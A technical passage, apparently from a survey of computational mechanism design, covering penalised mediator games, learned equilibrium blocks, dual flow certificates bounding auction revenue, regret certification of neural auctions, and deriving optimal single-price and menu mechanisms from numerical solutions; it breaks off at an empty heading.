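The prosecutor's problem shows how large the penalty λ on disobedience must be. The deviator plays the judge and looks for a profitable way to disobey. If the prosecutor always recommends conviction, the judge is right 30 per cent of the time by obeying and 70 per cent by always acquitting, so disobeying gains the judge 0.4. The prosecutor's score is then 1 − 0.4λ, compared with 0.6 for the best obedient scheme, so the obedient scheme scores higher when λ is above 1. If a correct verdict were worth only 0.01 to the judge instead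 of 1, the best scheme would be the same but λ would have to exceed 100.

A learning program needs a game it can play, and gᵢ is the difference between two payoffs, of which a single play produces only one. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a coin toss that the mediator cannot see:

1. On heads, all n players are direct, and the mediator scores 2u₀ plus 2λ times the sum of the players' payoffs.
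2. On tails, the deviator takes over one randomly chosen player, and the mediator scores −2λn times that player's payoff.

The penalised objective is the average over the two cases. The mediator cannot see the coin, so it must treat honest and dishonest players alike.

RegretNet also penalises gains from lying, but its score is not a linear function of its network weights, so training may stop at a poor auction. Rahme and colleagues also use a second player, the misreporter, but their game is not zero-sum. In the mediator's game, the score is linear in each side's strategy when the other side's is fixed, so standard methods for zero-sum games converge to the optimum. One such method is *counterfactual regret minimisation*, developed for poker, in which each side repeatedly shifts towards the actions that would have done better in earlier rounds. In the fastest version that Zhang and colleagues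 analysed, quadrupling the number of rounds halves the error in the mediator's average strategy.

### Searching for a revenue target

Large penalties make a solver's errors large relative to revenue. The experiment described below used λ = 25 with two bidders. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, scores in the coin-toss game run from −100 to 102. A solver with an error of 1 per cent of that range is off by about 2, which is more than the largest possible difference in revenue. Methods that store a separate number for every decision can be precise enough, but deep reinforcement learning usually cannot.

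The alternative is to fix a target τ for the mediator's payoff and ask whether any truthful mechanism reaches it. The deviator now collects either the shortfall τ − u₀ or one player's gain from deviating, or mixes these options. The value of this game to the mediator is never above zero, because the deviator can choose a player and then play honestly. It is zero if a truthful mechanism reaches the target and negative if none does. A binary search over τ then finds the optimum. If the original payoffs lie between 0 and 1, all payoffs in this game lie between −2 and 2, however large the critical penalty is.

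In the prosecutor's problem, the search first tries a conviction rate of 0.5, which is achievable, so the game's value is zero. It then tries 0.75. The prosecutor's best reply is to recommend conviction with probability 0.675, which leaves a shortfall of 0.075 and lets the judge gain 0.075 by disobeying. The value is −0.075, so the target is too high. A target of 0.625 is also too high, with a value of −0.0125. Seven such games locate the optimum of 0.6 to within 0.01.

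Binary search requires solving several games instead of one, but each needs less precision. For a precision of ε, Zhang and colleagues guarantee that no player can gain more than ε by deviating and that the mediator gets at least the optimum minus 2ε. This tolerance can allow a large error when the players have little at stake. If a correct verdict is worth 0.01 to the judge, a judge who is always told to convict gains only 0.004 by disobeying. At a precision of 0.01, the search would accept a conviction rate of 1 instead of 0.6.

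### Tests on games and auctions

Zhang and colleagues first compared the penalty method, without neural networks, with linear programming on 23 games, including small versions of poker, Battleship and bridge. They tried to find the best equilibrium of several kinds to within 1 per cent of each game's payoff range, with a limit of one hour. On 115 problems, covering five kinds of equilibrium, linear programming ran out of time on 38 and the penalty method on 16. In a smuggling game with 712,552 nodes, the penalty method found the best extensive-form correlated equilibrium in 3 minutes 34 seconds, and linear programming did not finish. The times for the penalty method are the best among several settings, so a user who has to find good settings would need longer.

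They then designed an auction with two rounds and two bidders. Each bidder has a budget of 1 for both rounds, and each value is 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1 with equal chance. With budgets, a bidder can sometimes gain by bidding below their value in an ordinary second-price auction. Suppose a bidder can buy the first item, worth 0.6 to them, for 0.5, and that the second item will be worth 1 to them and sell for 0.6. Buying the first item gains 0.1 but leaves too little money to buy the second, which would gain 0.4, so the bidder should bid low in the first round.

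With λ = 25 and 10,000 rounds of learning, the mediator found a mechanism that earns about 1.1 in total and leaves bidders almost nothing to gain by lying. It earned more than every second-price auction it was compared with, with or without a reserve price, and a first-price auction would earn more only if bidders were honest.

Myerson's auction, run separately in each round for bidders without budget limits, earns 0.5 a round, or 1 in total. Linking the rounds raises the total by about 10 per cent, to 1.1. This is nearly 80 per cent of the most that anyone could collect, since the items are worth 1.4 on average to whoever values them most.

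The mechanism gave an item away 8 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues explain that the prospect of a free item encourages bidders to spend their budgets earlier, which makes the bidding more competitive. The two-day sale works in a similar way. A buyer who values today's item at 1/2 or more pays 1 today. That would use up a budget of 1, but the buyer needs no savings because tomorrow's item is free. Economists had recently found the same feature by hand in sequential auctions.

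For larger auctions, Zhang and colleagues combined the binary search with *policy space response oracles*. In this method, each side keeps a collection of strategies, trains a neural network to respond to the other side's current mix of strategies, and adds the response to its collection. On the two-round auction, the combined method matched the earlier result to within a small error. With the penalty version, training failed because of the large range of scores.

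The larger auction had four rounds, budgets of 1, and values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 or 0.5. It again earned about 1.1, while no second-price auction earned more than 1. Separate Myerson auctions without budget limits would earn about 0.99, so the gain from linking the rounds is again around 10 per cent. But the deviator was also a trained network, and Zhang and colleagues warn that its responses are inexact, so it may have missed profitable lies.

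### Training through an equilibrium solver

The mediator in these games chooses which equilibrium the players follow. A designer who can only change the payoffs, for example with taxes or bonuses, has to predict the equilibrium. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026) train a neural network for this case in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*.

Suppose a father wants his two children to put up a Christmas tree and will see only whether it is up. The tree always goes up if both help, and goes up half the time if only one does. Helping costs each child 1, and the father promises each child a payment w if the tree is up. Helping raises the chance of success by 1/2 whatever the other child does, so each child helps if w is at least 2. Such contracts have no simple formula when there are many actions and outcomes and the costs differ.

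Thoma and colleagues join two networks. The *mechanism generator* takes a description of the problem and produces a game, for example by adding payments to the children's costs. The *equilibrium block*, which they train first and then freeze, takes any game of up to 16 × 16 actions and predicts how the players will behave. The designer's loss depends on that behaviour, so they train the generator by passing the derivative of that loss back through the frozen block.

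This requires an equilibrium that is unique and changes smoothly with the payoffs. A game can have many Nash equilibria, and they can appear or vanish when a payoff changes slightly. Approximate correlated equilibria form a convex set, and exactly one of them has the highest *entropy*, meaning that it spreads probability as evenly as the constraints allow. Thoma and colleagues use this equilibrium, letting players forgo gains of up to 0.01 so that its derivative exists almost everywhere. They do the same for *coarse* correlated equilibria, where each player decides whether to follow a recommended action before seeing it.

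Thoma and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In contract design, they measured how much more an employer earns than without a contract. In the inverse problem, the generator must invent a game whose equilibrium matches a given pattern of play, and they measured the equilibrium's Kullback-Leibler divergence from that pattern, which is zero for a perfect match. In machine scheduling, taxes must lead two players to spread their jobs so that the busiest machine finishes sooner. They evaluated every design twice, first with the behaviour the block predicted and then with the equilibrium from an exact solver.

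| Task | Equilibrium | Result under the block | Result under the exact solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts: employer's gain | Correlated | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| | Coarse | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| Inverse problem: divergence from target | Correlated | 0.056 | 0.175 |
| | Coarse | 0.043 | 0.071 |
| Scheduling: change in finishing time | Correlated | −0.339 | −0.096 |
| | Coarse | −0.211 | −0.050 |

The designs still help on average under the exact solver, and the inverse results are well below the 0.400 divergence of uniformly random play. But most of the gain in scheduling disappears, as does four-fifths of the gain from contracts with correlated equilibria. Thoma and colleagues suspect that the generator learned to exploit errors in the block, much as RegretFormer's revenue benefited from lies that its training missed. Under the exact solver, 48 per cent of the contracts with correlated equilibria left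 the employer worse off than no contract. An employer could avoid this by solving the game exactly before offering the contract.

A local search starting from the generated contracts and using the exact solver raised the gain from 0.05 to 0.29, so the generator may be most useful as a source of starting points. Thoma and colleagues also suggest training the block further on the games that the generator produces. The computation needed for each prediction grows in proportion to the size of the payoff table, which limits the number of players.

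## Proving how close a computed auction is to optimal

A designer who has computed an auction wants to know how much more the best possible auction could earn. The revenue of any truthful auction is a lower bound on the optimal revenue, and any feasible solution of the dual problem gives an upper bound.

A poor search makes the bounds looser but not invalid. A network that settles on a poor auction still gives a valid lower bound if the auction is truthful, and a dual solver that stops early still gives a valid upper bound.

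### Flows and virtual values

Cai, Devanur and Weinberg (2018), in *A Duality-Based Unified Approach to Bayesian Mechanism Design*, interpret dual solutions as flows. Take one buyer whose types t have probabilities f(t). The dual puts a non-negative weight λ(t, t′) on the constraint that type t must not gain by reporting t′. Think of λ(t, t′) as an amount of liquid flowing from t to t′. Each type also receives f(t) from outside. Staying out of the auction counts as one more report, called the *sink*, where all the liquid ends up. The flow is *conserved* if, at every type,

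flow out (including to the sink) = f(t) + flow in from other types.

To get a bound, add every truthfulness constraint, multiplied by its weight, to the expected revenue. A truthful mechanism satisfies all the constraints, so the total is at least its revenue. In this total, the payment p(t) has the coefficient f(t) plus flow in minus flow out. If that coefficient is not zero for some type, a suitable payment makes the total as large as one likes, and the bound is useless. If the flow is conserved, all the payments cancel, leaving

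revenue ≤ Σ f(t) Φⱼ(t) qⱼ(t), summed over types and items,

where qⱼ(t) is the probability that type t gets item j and

Φⱼ(t) = tⱼ − (1/f(t)) Σ λ(t′, t)(t′ⱼ − tⱼ), summed over the other types t′.

Φⱼ(t), the virtual value of item j to a buyer of type t, is the true value minus a correction for buyers of other types who would be tempted to pose as t. The right-hand side no longer contains payments, so it is largest when the buyer gets every item with a positive virtual value and no others. The expected sum of the positive virtual values is therefore an upper bound on revenue.

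With one item, Myerson's virtual values come from sending flow from each value to the next one down. In the example with values 4, 5 and 10 at probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, a flow of 1/4 goes from 10 to 5 and a flow of 1/2 goes from 5 to 4. The virtual value of 10 is 10, that of 5 is 5 − 4 × 1/4 × 5 = 0, and that of 4 is 4 − 2 × 1/2 × 1 = 3. With two such bidders, the resulting upper bound on revenue is 5.875, which is higher than the optimal revenue of 5.5.

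Cai and colleagues obtain ironing by adding loops to the flow. Adding 1/2 in each direction between 4 and 5 still conserves the flow. It raises the virtual value of 5 by 2 and lowers that of 4 by 1, so both become 2, and the bound drops to 5.5.

### A certificate by hand

A seller offers two items to one buyer, who values each independently at 1 or 2 with equal chance. The linear program's solution sells the pair for 3 and earns 9/4 in expectation. The following flow proves that no mechanism earns more.

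| Type | Flow in from other types | Flow out | Virtual values | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2,2) | 0 | 1/8 to (1,2), 1/8 to (2,1) | 2 and 2 | 4 |
| (1,2) | 1/8 | 1/4 to (1,1), 1/8 to the sink | 1/2 and 2 | 2.5 |
| (2,1) | 1/8 | 1/4 to (1,1), 1/8 to the sink | 2 and 1/2 | 2.5 |
| (1,1) | 1/2 | 3/4 to the sink | 0 and 0 | 0 |

Each type has probability 1/4, and in every row the flow out equals the flow in plus 1/4. Type (1,2) receives 1/8 from (2,2), whose value for item 1 is higher by 1, so its virtual value for item 1 is 1 − 4 × 1/8 = 1/2. Both types value item 2 at 2, so the virtual value of (1,2) for item 2 stays at 2. Type (1,1) receives 1/4 from a type whose value for item 1 is higher by 1 and 1/4 from a type whose value for item 2 is higher by 1, so both its virtual values are 1 − 4 × 1/4 = 0. Summing each type's virtual values over the two items and averaging over the types gives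 (4 + 2.5 + 2.5 + 0)/4 = 9/4.

Other flows give valid but looser upper bounds on revenue. If every type's flow goes straight to the sink, the virtual values equal the true values and the bound is 3. If all of (2,2)'s flow goes to (1,1) and the mixed types' flow goes to the sink, the bound is 2.5.

Cai and colleagues show that a mechanism's revenue equals its expected virtual value exactly when every constraint that carries flow is tight, which suggests putting flow only on tight constraints. When the pair costs 3, type (2,2) gains 1 whether it tells the truth or claims to be a mixed type, and the mixed types gain nothing whether they buy or not. The flow above uses only tight constraints like these.

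The same flow shows where a weaker mechanism loses money. Pricing each item at 2 earns 2, which is 1/4 short of the optimum. Each mixed type leaves one item unsold, with a virtual value of 1/2, so the loss is 2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/4. Pricing each item at 1 also earns 2. The seller then sells everything but leaves each mixed type a gain of 1. The constraint that this gain must be at least 0 has a weight of 1/8 for each mixed type, so the loss is 2 × 1/8 × 1 = 1/4.

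### Flows for several bidders

With several bidders, the seller gives each item to the bidder with the highest virtual value for it, or keeps it if none is positive. The upper bound is the expected sum of the winning virtual values across items. A BIC bound uses one flow per bidder, while a DSIC bound can use a different flow for each combination of rivals' reports, because the truthfulness constraints must hold for every combination.

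In the 1-or-2 example with two bidders, a flow much like the one that Liu and colleagues use proves that no DSIC auction earns more than 25/8. If the rival values both items at 1, the flow is the one in the table. If the rival values exactly one item at 2, each type that values the other item at 2 sends all its flow to the otherwise identical type that values that item at 1. If the rival values both items at 2, all the flow goes straight to the sink.

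An item that at least one bidder values at 2 then has a highest virtual value of 2. There are 1.5 such items on average, which contribute 3. An item that both bidders value at 1 has a positive virtual value, 1/2, only if exactly one bidder values the other item at 2. This happens with probability 1/4 and contributes 1/8. The bound is therefore 25/8, which Yao's auction earns. It does not apply to BIC auctions, which can earn up to 51/16.

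A certificate can also be exact for continuous values. Okada and Mikami prove their auction optimal by choosing virtual values that are the same for both bidders whenever one bidder wins both items, so the seller has no reason to prefer either bidder. When the auction splits the items, the winner of an item has a virtual value of c + (3x − 1)/2 for it and the loser has c + 3x/2, where c is the lowest possible value and x is the bidder's own value for the item minus c. The winner's virtual value is higher only if their value exceeds the loser's by more than 1/3, which is the surcharge for buying a single item.

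In the earlier example with c = 10, bidder 1 values the two items at 10.9 and 10.2, and bidder 2 values them at 10.3 and 10.6. The virtual values for the first item are 10.85 for bidder 1 and 10.45 for bidder 2, so bidder 1 gets it. The virtual values for the second item are 10.3 and 10.4, so bidder 2 gets it.

A flow that works for every prior is usually looser. For one additive buyer, Cai and colleagues group types by their favourite item and run Myerson's flow on that item within each group. The favourite item then has Myerson's virtual value, and the other items keep their true values. For two items with values uniform on [0,1], this gives an upper bound of 0.75 on revenue, while the average total value is 1 and the optimal revenue is about 0.549. A version for many additive buyers with independent values shows that the better of two simple auctions earns at least 1/8 of the optimal BIC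 revenue. The first auction sells the items separately by Myerson's rule, and the second charges each bidder an entry fee to a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves auction. The previous guarantee was 1/69.

### A network that produces valid flows

The best flow on a grid solves a linear program as unwieldy as the original. With two items and 50 possible values for each, each of two bidders has 2,500 types, which makes 6.25 million pairs of true and reported types. The program needs a weight for each pair at each of the rival's 2,500 types, or about 31 billion weights for the two bidders.

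Jiang and colleagues train a neural network to produce the weights. A network that output them directly would almost never conserve flow, and even a small violation would invalidate the bound. Their network instead takes the rivals' values and outputs, for each type of the bidder, the shares of its flow that go to each other type and to the sink. These shares define an *absorbing Markov chain*, a random process that moves from state to state until it reaches one it cannot leave, here the sink. The total flow μ(t) through each type then follows from a system of linear equations,

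μ(t) = f(t) + Σ μ(t′) Π(t′, t), summed over the types t′,

where Π(t′, t) is the share that t′ sends to t. The weights are λ(t, t′) = μ(t) Π(t, t′), and they conserve flow whatever shares the network chooses.

The hand certificate takes this form if (2,2) sends half its flow to each mixed type, and each mixed type sends 2/3 of its flow to (1,1) and 1/3 to the sink. The equations then give totals of 1/4 for (2,2), 3/8 for each mixed type and 3/4 for (1,1). Each mixed type therefore sends 3/8 × 2/3 = 1/4 to (1,1), as in the table.

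Jiang and colleagues make every type send at least a small share ε directly to the sink, so the equations always have a solution. This loosens the bound slightly. In the hand certificate, (2,2) would send a little less to the mixed types, and the bound would rise to 9/4 + ε/4. During training they lower ε from 0.01 to 0.000005.

Training draws value profiles at random and adjusts the network to reduce the average of the highest positive virtual values. Apart from rounding errors, even a badly trained network gives a valid bound, though a loose one. A badly trained RegretNet, by contrast, is an untruthful auction, and its stated revenue is neither an upper nor a lower bound. Jiang and colleagues compute the final bound by summing over every profile on the grid, since an average over random profiles would be only an estimate. Their largest case took 5 to 10 hours to train.

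### From a grid to continuous values

The bound so far applies to values rounded up to a grid, which overstates revenue. For uniform values, Jiang and colleagues *lift* the flow to the continuous problem. Each grid point w stands for the cell of values that round up to it. If w sends flow to w′, then each value in w's cell sends flow to the value at the same position in the cell of w′. All cells have the same probability, so the flow is still conserved. The distance between sender and receiver is also unchanged, so the correction in the virtual value stays the same, and only the true value falls. The lifted virtual value is therefore

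Φⱼ(v) = Φⱼ(w) − (wⱼ − vⱼ).

The written proof for continuous values instead spreads each flow evenly over the receiving cell. This flow is also conserved, but it gives different virtual values, so the formula requires the same-position flow.

With one buyer and one item, take a grid with just the values 1/2 and 1. The value 1 sends its probability of 1/2 to the value 1/2, so the virtual values are 1 and 0 and the grid bound is 1/2. After lifting, values above 1/2 have virtual value v, which averages 3/4, and values below 1/2 have negative virtual values. The bound becomes 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The true optimum is 1/4, so lifting halves the error. It also halves the error for any grid with an even number k of points, from 1/(2k) to 1/(4k).

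### How tight the bounds are

Jiang and colleagues first tested the method on Yao's auctions, where each value is one of two numbers, so no lifting is needed. In all seven cases, with two to eight bidders, the bound matched the known optimum to four decimal places. RegretNet's reported revenue exceeded the optimum in six of them.

For one additive buyer and two uniform items, the lifted bound was 0.558 on a grid of 50 values per item and 0.552 on a grid of 200. Manelli and Vincent found that the optimum is 0.549, so the bound from the finer grid is within 0.6 per cent of it.

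For two additive bidders and two uniform items, the optimum is unknown. The bounds fall as the grid gets finer:

| Values per item | Bound for the grid | Lifted bound for continuous values |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5625 | 1.1861 |
| 4 | 1.2276 | 1.0422 |
| 10 | 1.0234 | 0.9437 |
| 25 | 0.9433 | 0.9117 |
| 50 | 0.9082 | 0.8919 |

On the grids where a linear program could find the exact optimum, the network's bound was at most 0.21 per cent above it. The figure of 0.892 comes from the lifted bound on the finest grid. The next table compares the bounds with two learned auctions.

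| Uniform values on [0,1] | GemNet (truthful) | RegretNet (stated revenue) | Upper bound for DSIC auctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bidders, 2 items | 0.876 | 0.908 | 0.892 |
| 3 bidders, 2 items | 1.079 | 1.111 | 1.120 |

In 2024, Wang and colleagues conjectured that GemNet's auctions were essentially optimal. The bounds prove that GemNet earns at least 98.2 per cent of the optimum with two bidders and 96.3 per cent with three, and the true figures may be higher. Lifting lowers the two-bidder bound from 0.908 to 0.892. If this halves the grid error here too, the optimum is about 0.876, which is GemNet's own revenue. The same extrapolation gives 0.547 for the one-buyer problem, where the optimum is 0.549. This suggests, but does not prove, that most of the remaining gap comes from the grid.

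With two bidders, no DSIC auction can earn RegretNet's 0.908, so at least 0.016 of that revenue depends on bidders reporting truthfully when they would gain by lying. That network's average regret was only 0.001. The RegretNet that Dütting and colleagues trained had a reported revenue of 0.878, which is below the bound, and a regret of about 0.0003. With three bidders, RegretNet's 1.111 is also below the bound of 1.120, so a truthful auction might earn that much. GemNet's 1.079 is the highest revenue known for a truthful auction in this comparison.

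### Why other distributions are harder

Jiang and colleagues also tried values drawn from the Beta(1,2) distribution, whose density 2(1 − v) falls steadily to zero at v = 1. They report bounds of 0.588 for two bidders and 0.760 for three, compared with GemNet revenues of 0.558 and 0.733. These bounds apply only to the grid version of the problem.

Lifting does not work here because cells of equal size have different probabilities, so a flow that keeps its position within the cell is no longer conserved. The optimal revenue of the rounded problem is not automatically an upper bound either, since with several items higher values can lower the optimal revenue. Jiang and colleagues also cut the grid off at 0.99, because computing the virtual values requires dividing by a density that vanishes at 1.

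They do prove a bound for general distributions, which adds a correction to the grid figure. The correction is the number of items times the grid step times an average of the flow into each type divided by the type's probability. It vanishes as the grid gets finer if the minimum share ε sent to the sink stays fixed, but a tight bound needs a very small ε, and the correction can then be large. For one uniform item, Myerson's flow passes from each value to the one just below it. On a grid of k points, the correction is (k − 1)/(2k) and the grid bound is 1/4 + 1/(2k), so the total is 3/4 on every grid, which is more than the buyer's average value of 1/2 for the item.

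### Certifying regret

When an auction is only approximately truthful, a designer can compute its regret exactly instead of estimating it. *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks* (Curry, Goldstein and colleagues, 2020) does this by writing the search for a bidder's best misreport as an integer program. Most units in these auction networks output max(0, x), which is linear on either side of zero, so one yes-or-no variable per unit records which side applies. The solver finds the best misreport over all possible bids, whereas gradient ascent may stop at a worse one.

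Two parts of RegretNet are not piecewise linear and had to change. One was the softmax, which was replaced with a *sparsemax* that outputs the probabilities closest to the raw scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of 1, 0 and 0, where the softmax would give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

The payment was harder to handle, because RegretNet computes it by multiplying a fraction by the reported value of the allocation, and both depend on the misreport. Curry and colleagues tried a solver that accepts such products, but it was slow. They also tried letting the network output the payment directly and penalising charges above the bidder's value. This made the programs faster to solve, but at about 5 per cent of profiles truthful bidders paid slightly more than their value, by at most 0.0083.

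For two bidders and two uniform items, the networks had stated revenues of 0.874 to 0.882. Gradient ascent estimated a bidder's average regret at 0.006 to 0.011, but the certified regret was 0.011 to 0.017. Across all the tests, gradient ascent found between 53 and 84 per cent of the certified regret. At a few profiles, a bidder could gain about 0.1 by misreporting.

Certified regret also makes it fair to apply a conversion that Rahme and colleagues cite. The conversion turns a one-buyer auction with revenue P and regret R into a truthful one with revenue at least (√P − √R)². One of Curry and colleagues' one-buyer networks had revenue 0.569 and certified regret 0.004. This guarantees a truthful revenue of only about 0.478, less than the 0.5 that a seller gets from pricing each item at 1/2.

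Each certificate covers one bidder at one value profile, so an average over 1,000 profiles has sampling error and may miss a rare profile where a bidder gains a lot by lying. The integer programs also slow down as items are added, because each bidder has more ways to lie. With three bidders, a certificate took 5 seconds on average for two items and 72 seconds for three. With two bidders and three items, it took 161 seconds.

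Checking every profile at once is possible in simpler settings. *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation* used integer programs to verify that small RegretNet-style networks for single-item auctions were fully strategy-proof. Verification took 21 to 100 minutes for the ten auctions tested.

### Checking a claim of optimality

A reader can test a claim that a computed auction is optimal, or nearly so, with the following checks:

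1. **Match the problems.** The auction and the upper bound must use the same prior, the same kind of buyers and the same truthfulness requirement. A BIC bound also limits DSIC auctions, but a DSIC bound does not limit BIC auctions.
2. **Find out why the auction is truthful.** If it is truthful by construction, its revenue is a lower bound on the optimum. If the evidence is a low regret, ask how thorough the search for lies was. A revenue above a valid upper bound means that some bidder can gain by lying or that the seller has broken another constraint.
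3. **Check that the seller can run it.** No item may go to two bidders, including at profiles between grid points, and no truthful bidder may pay more than their allocation is worth.
4. **Allow for sampling error.** Revenue in Curry and colleagues' two-bidder auctions varied between profiles with a standard deviation of about 0.29. An average over 10,000 profiles therefore has a standard error of about 0.003, more than the difference between GemNet's 0.876 and the 0.878 reported for RegretNet.
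5. **Recompute the upper bound from the flow.** Check conservation at every type, work out the virtual values, and sum over all profiles. This takes no knowledge of how the solver found the flow.
6. **Ask which values the bound covers.** A bound for a grid says nothing certain about continuous values without a lifting step or a correction.
7. **Trace the remaining gap.** Look for constraints that carry flow but are not tight, and for items that the auction does not give to the bidder with the highest positive virtual value. If there are none, the auction is optimal. Otherwise, either the auction or the flow can still improve, and the size of each discrepancy shows where to look first.

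## Turning a numerical solution into a rule or a theorem

A solver returns the answer for one prior, as a table of numbers or a set of network weights. To cover other priors or more items, a designer has to find the rule behind the numbers and prove that it is optimal. The usual steps are:

1. Solve a few small cases numerically.
2. Plot which types get which items, and look for regions with simple boundaries.
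3. Guess a rule that has the same regions, and set its prices by calculus.
4. Extend the rule to any number of items or to a family of priors.
5. Find a dual solution whose value equals the rule's revenue, which proves that the rule is optimal.

### One price for every item

Hashimoto and colleagues took these steps for a unit-demand buyer, who wants only one of the n items. They trained RochetNet on three cases: two items with values uniform on [0,1], two items whose values have distribution functions x^(1/2) and x², and three items with values uniform on [1,2]. In all three plots, the buyer got an item when their highest value passed a threshold.

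This suggests charging one price p for any item. Suppose item j's value has distribution function x^aⱼ on [0,1], which is uniform if aⱼ = 1, and let A be the sum of the exponents aⱼ. All the values are below p with probability p^A, so the seller's expected revenue is p(1 − p^A), which is highest at p = (A + 1)^(−1/A). For two uniform items, A = 2, so the price is 1/√3, or about 0.577, and revenue is about 0.385. In the second test case, A = 2.5, so the price is about 0.606 and revenue is about 0.433.

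Hashimoto and colleagues use four uniform items to explain why a single price can be optimal for items whose values have different distributions. Suppose the seller must sell items 1, 2 and 3 as a group, from which the buyer uses the best one. The best of three uniform values has distribution function x³, so the seller in effect has two items, with distribution functions x³ and x. This seller has fewer options than one who can sell the four items separately, but can still charge a single price. If a single price is optimal for four uniform items, it must therefore be optimal here too. The argument works only for whole-number exponents, so the general theorem needs a dual solution.

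### Reading the dual off a plot

Hashimoto and colleagues also solved the dual for two uniform items numerically, once as a linear program on a grid and once by training neural networks. Both methods gave plots with simple shapes, from which they worked out exact formulas. Let m be the higher of the buyer's two values. The main dual function is

z = max(0, (3m − 1/m)/2).

The quantity z is zero until m reaches 1/√3, the optimal price, and then rises to 1 at m = 1. The solution also gives each item j a weight wⱼ = z·xⱼ/m, where xⱼ is the buyer's value for the item. This weight is never more than z.

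To see why ∫z is an upper bound on revenue, let u be the buyer's utility in any truthful mechanism. Its partial derivatives are the chances of getting each item and add up to at most 1, so w₁∂₁u + w₂∂₂u ≤ z. We can integrate the left side by parts over the square. Each wⱼ is 1 where xⱼ = 1 and 0 where xⱼ = 0, and ∂₁w₁ + ∂₂w₂ is 3 where z is positive and 0 elsewhere. So ∫z is at least the integral of u along the two upper edges, minus 3∫u. This expression is the revenue, as integrating the buyer's payment, x·∇u − u, by parts shows. Since m has density 2m, ∫z is the integral of 3m² − 1 from 1/√3 to 1, which is 0.385, the same as the revenue from the single price.

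For other exponents, the formula becomes ((A + 1)m − m^(1−A))/A times the prior density, again cut off at zero, and the same argument works. Dual plots can also be informative for additive buyers. Jiang and colleagues trained a flow network that recovered the diagonal boundary of Manelli and Vincent's menu without being given its form.

### An exact threshold

The third test case suggested that a single price can also be optimal when values do not start at zero. Hashimoto and colleagues proved exactly when this is so. For n items with values uniform on [c, c+1], a single price is optimal if and only if c is at most c*, the only solution between 0 and n of

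(n + 1)ⁿ − (n − c)ⁿ − n²(c + 1)(n − c)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.

The threshold c* is 1 for two items, (11 − √33)/4 or about 1.31 for three, and about 1.57 for four.

An equivalent condition is that the best single price is at most n/(n + 1) times the highest possible value, c + 1. For two items and c = 1, the best single price is 4/3, exactly two-thirds of 2, so the condition just holds. For c = 2 it is about 2.215, more than two-thirds of 3, so the condition fails. About 95 per cent of buyers pay this price, which earns about 2.113. The seller can earn more by charging extra to buyers who care which item they get. For example, charging 2.115 for an item picked by a coin toss and 2.282 for the buyer's own choice earns about 2.133.

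The proof writes revenue as a weighted total of the buyer's utility over all types. The weight is c + 1 per unit of area on the faces where some value is at its maximum, and −(n + 1) per unit of volume inside. The dual solution moves the inner weight out to these faces along diagonals, on which all values rise equally. Near the top corner, the weight moved to the faces is (n + 1)(c + 1 − p), where p is the price, and it must be at least c + 1. If it is smaller, Hashimoto and colleagues prove that no other dual solution can match the single price's revenue, so the price is not optimal.

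The threshold rises with the number of items n and always exceeds (ln n)/3, so for any c, a single price is optimal once there are enough items. This is because the buyer's highest value is then almost always close to c + 1. For an additive buyer with the same prior, by contrast, selling only the full bundle eventually stops being optimal as items are added.

The networks produced plots for three cases and an approximate dual for one, and Hashimoto and colleagues worked out the formulas, the extension to n items and unequal exponents, the threshold and the proofs. They could not have located the threshold precisely from a plot, because the loss from using a single price shrinks to zero there and training error would hide it. They concede that someone might have found such a simple mechanism without a computer, but think deriving it from first principles would have been nearly infeasible.

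### What MenuNet found

Shen, Tang and Zuo (2018), in *Computer-aided mechanism design*, had already used a neural network, MenuNet, to arrive at a theorem for two items and one additive buyer. MenuNet's menus earned within 0.02 per cent of the optimal revenue in all eight settings they list.

One setting was new. The buyer's values are uniform on the triangle v₁/c + v₂ ≤ 1, with c at least 1, so a high value for one item rules out a high value for the other. Guided by the plots, Shen and colleagues found two forms of optimal menu:

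- If c is at most 4/3, the seller offers only the pair, for √(c/3).
- If c is larger, the seller offers the pair for 2c/3 − √(c(c − 1))/3, or item 2 with a 1/c chance of item 1 for 2/3. The paper's introduction prints a plus sign in the price of the pair, but the theorem it proves has a minus.

With c = 2, the prices (0.862 and 2/3) and the revenue (0.549) are the same as for two independent uniform items. This is because substituting a = v₁/2 + v₂ and b = v₁/2 turns the triangle into the half of the unit square where a is at least b, with the lottery worth a and the pair worth a + b. Banning lotteries in this case reduces revenue by 0.14 per cent.

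The proof for larger c again matches positive weight with negative weight. Weight moves only within each region, so the plot shows where to match it. In the lottery's region, the positive weight at each point on the slanted edge equals the negative weight along a vertical line of length 1/3 below it. The region is therefore 1/3 deep, which is why the lottery costs 2/3. Shen and colleagues found no simple formula for the pair's region, so they proved that a suitable matching exists without constructing it.

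They also limited the menu to three options, counting the option to buy nothing. For two items with independent uniform values, the network returned an asymmetric menu, although the prior is symmetric. It sells item 1 for 2/3 or the pair for 5/6, and earns 59/108, or about 0.5463. The best symmetric menu of this size sells only the pair and earns 0.5443, and the unrestricted optimum is 0.5492.

A dual solution cannot prove that this menu is the best of its size, because it bounds the revenue of every mechanism, including larger menus. Shen and colleagues instead showed that a menu can always include the pair without losing revenue. If the most expensive option is something else, the seller can replace it with the pair at the same price, which can only increase the number of buyers who pay it. They then optimised the remaining numbers case by case.

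Sometimes an auction found by optimisation is proved optimal only years later. In 2007, Philippe Jehiel, Moritz Meyer-ter-Vehn and Benny Moldovanu optimised over a family of auctions for two bidders and two items with uniform values, and found the surcharge of 1/3 for splitting the items. In 2026, Okada and Mikami proved that if the seller must sell both items, the auction with this surcharge is the best DSIC auction for values uniform on [c, c+1] at every c. Its revenue is 2c + 637/810.

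Okada and Mikami's threshold of c = 91/15 for a seller who may keep the items may not be exact, unlike the one for a unit-demand buyer. It comes from how low the virtual values in their dual solution can go, and they still consider the auction with a reserve price a candidate for the optimum down to c = 5/4.

### Mechanisms written as code

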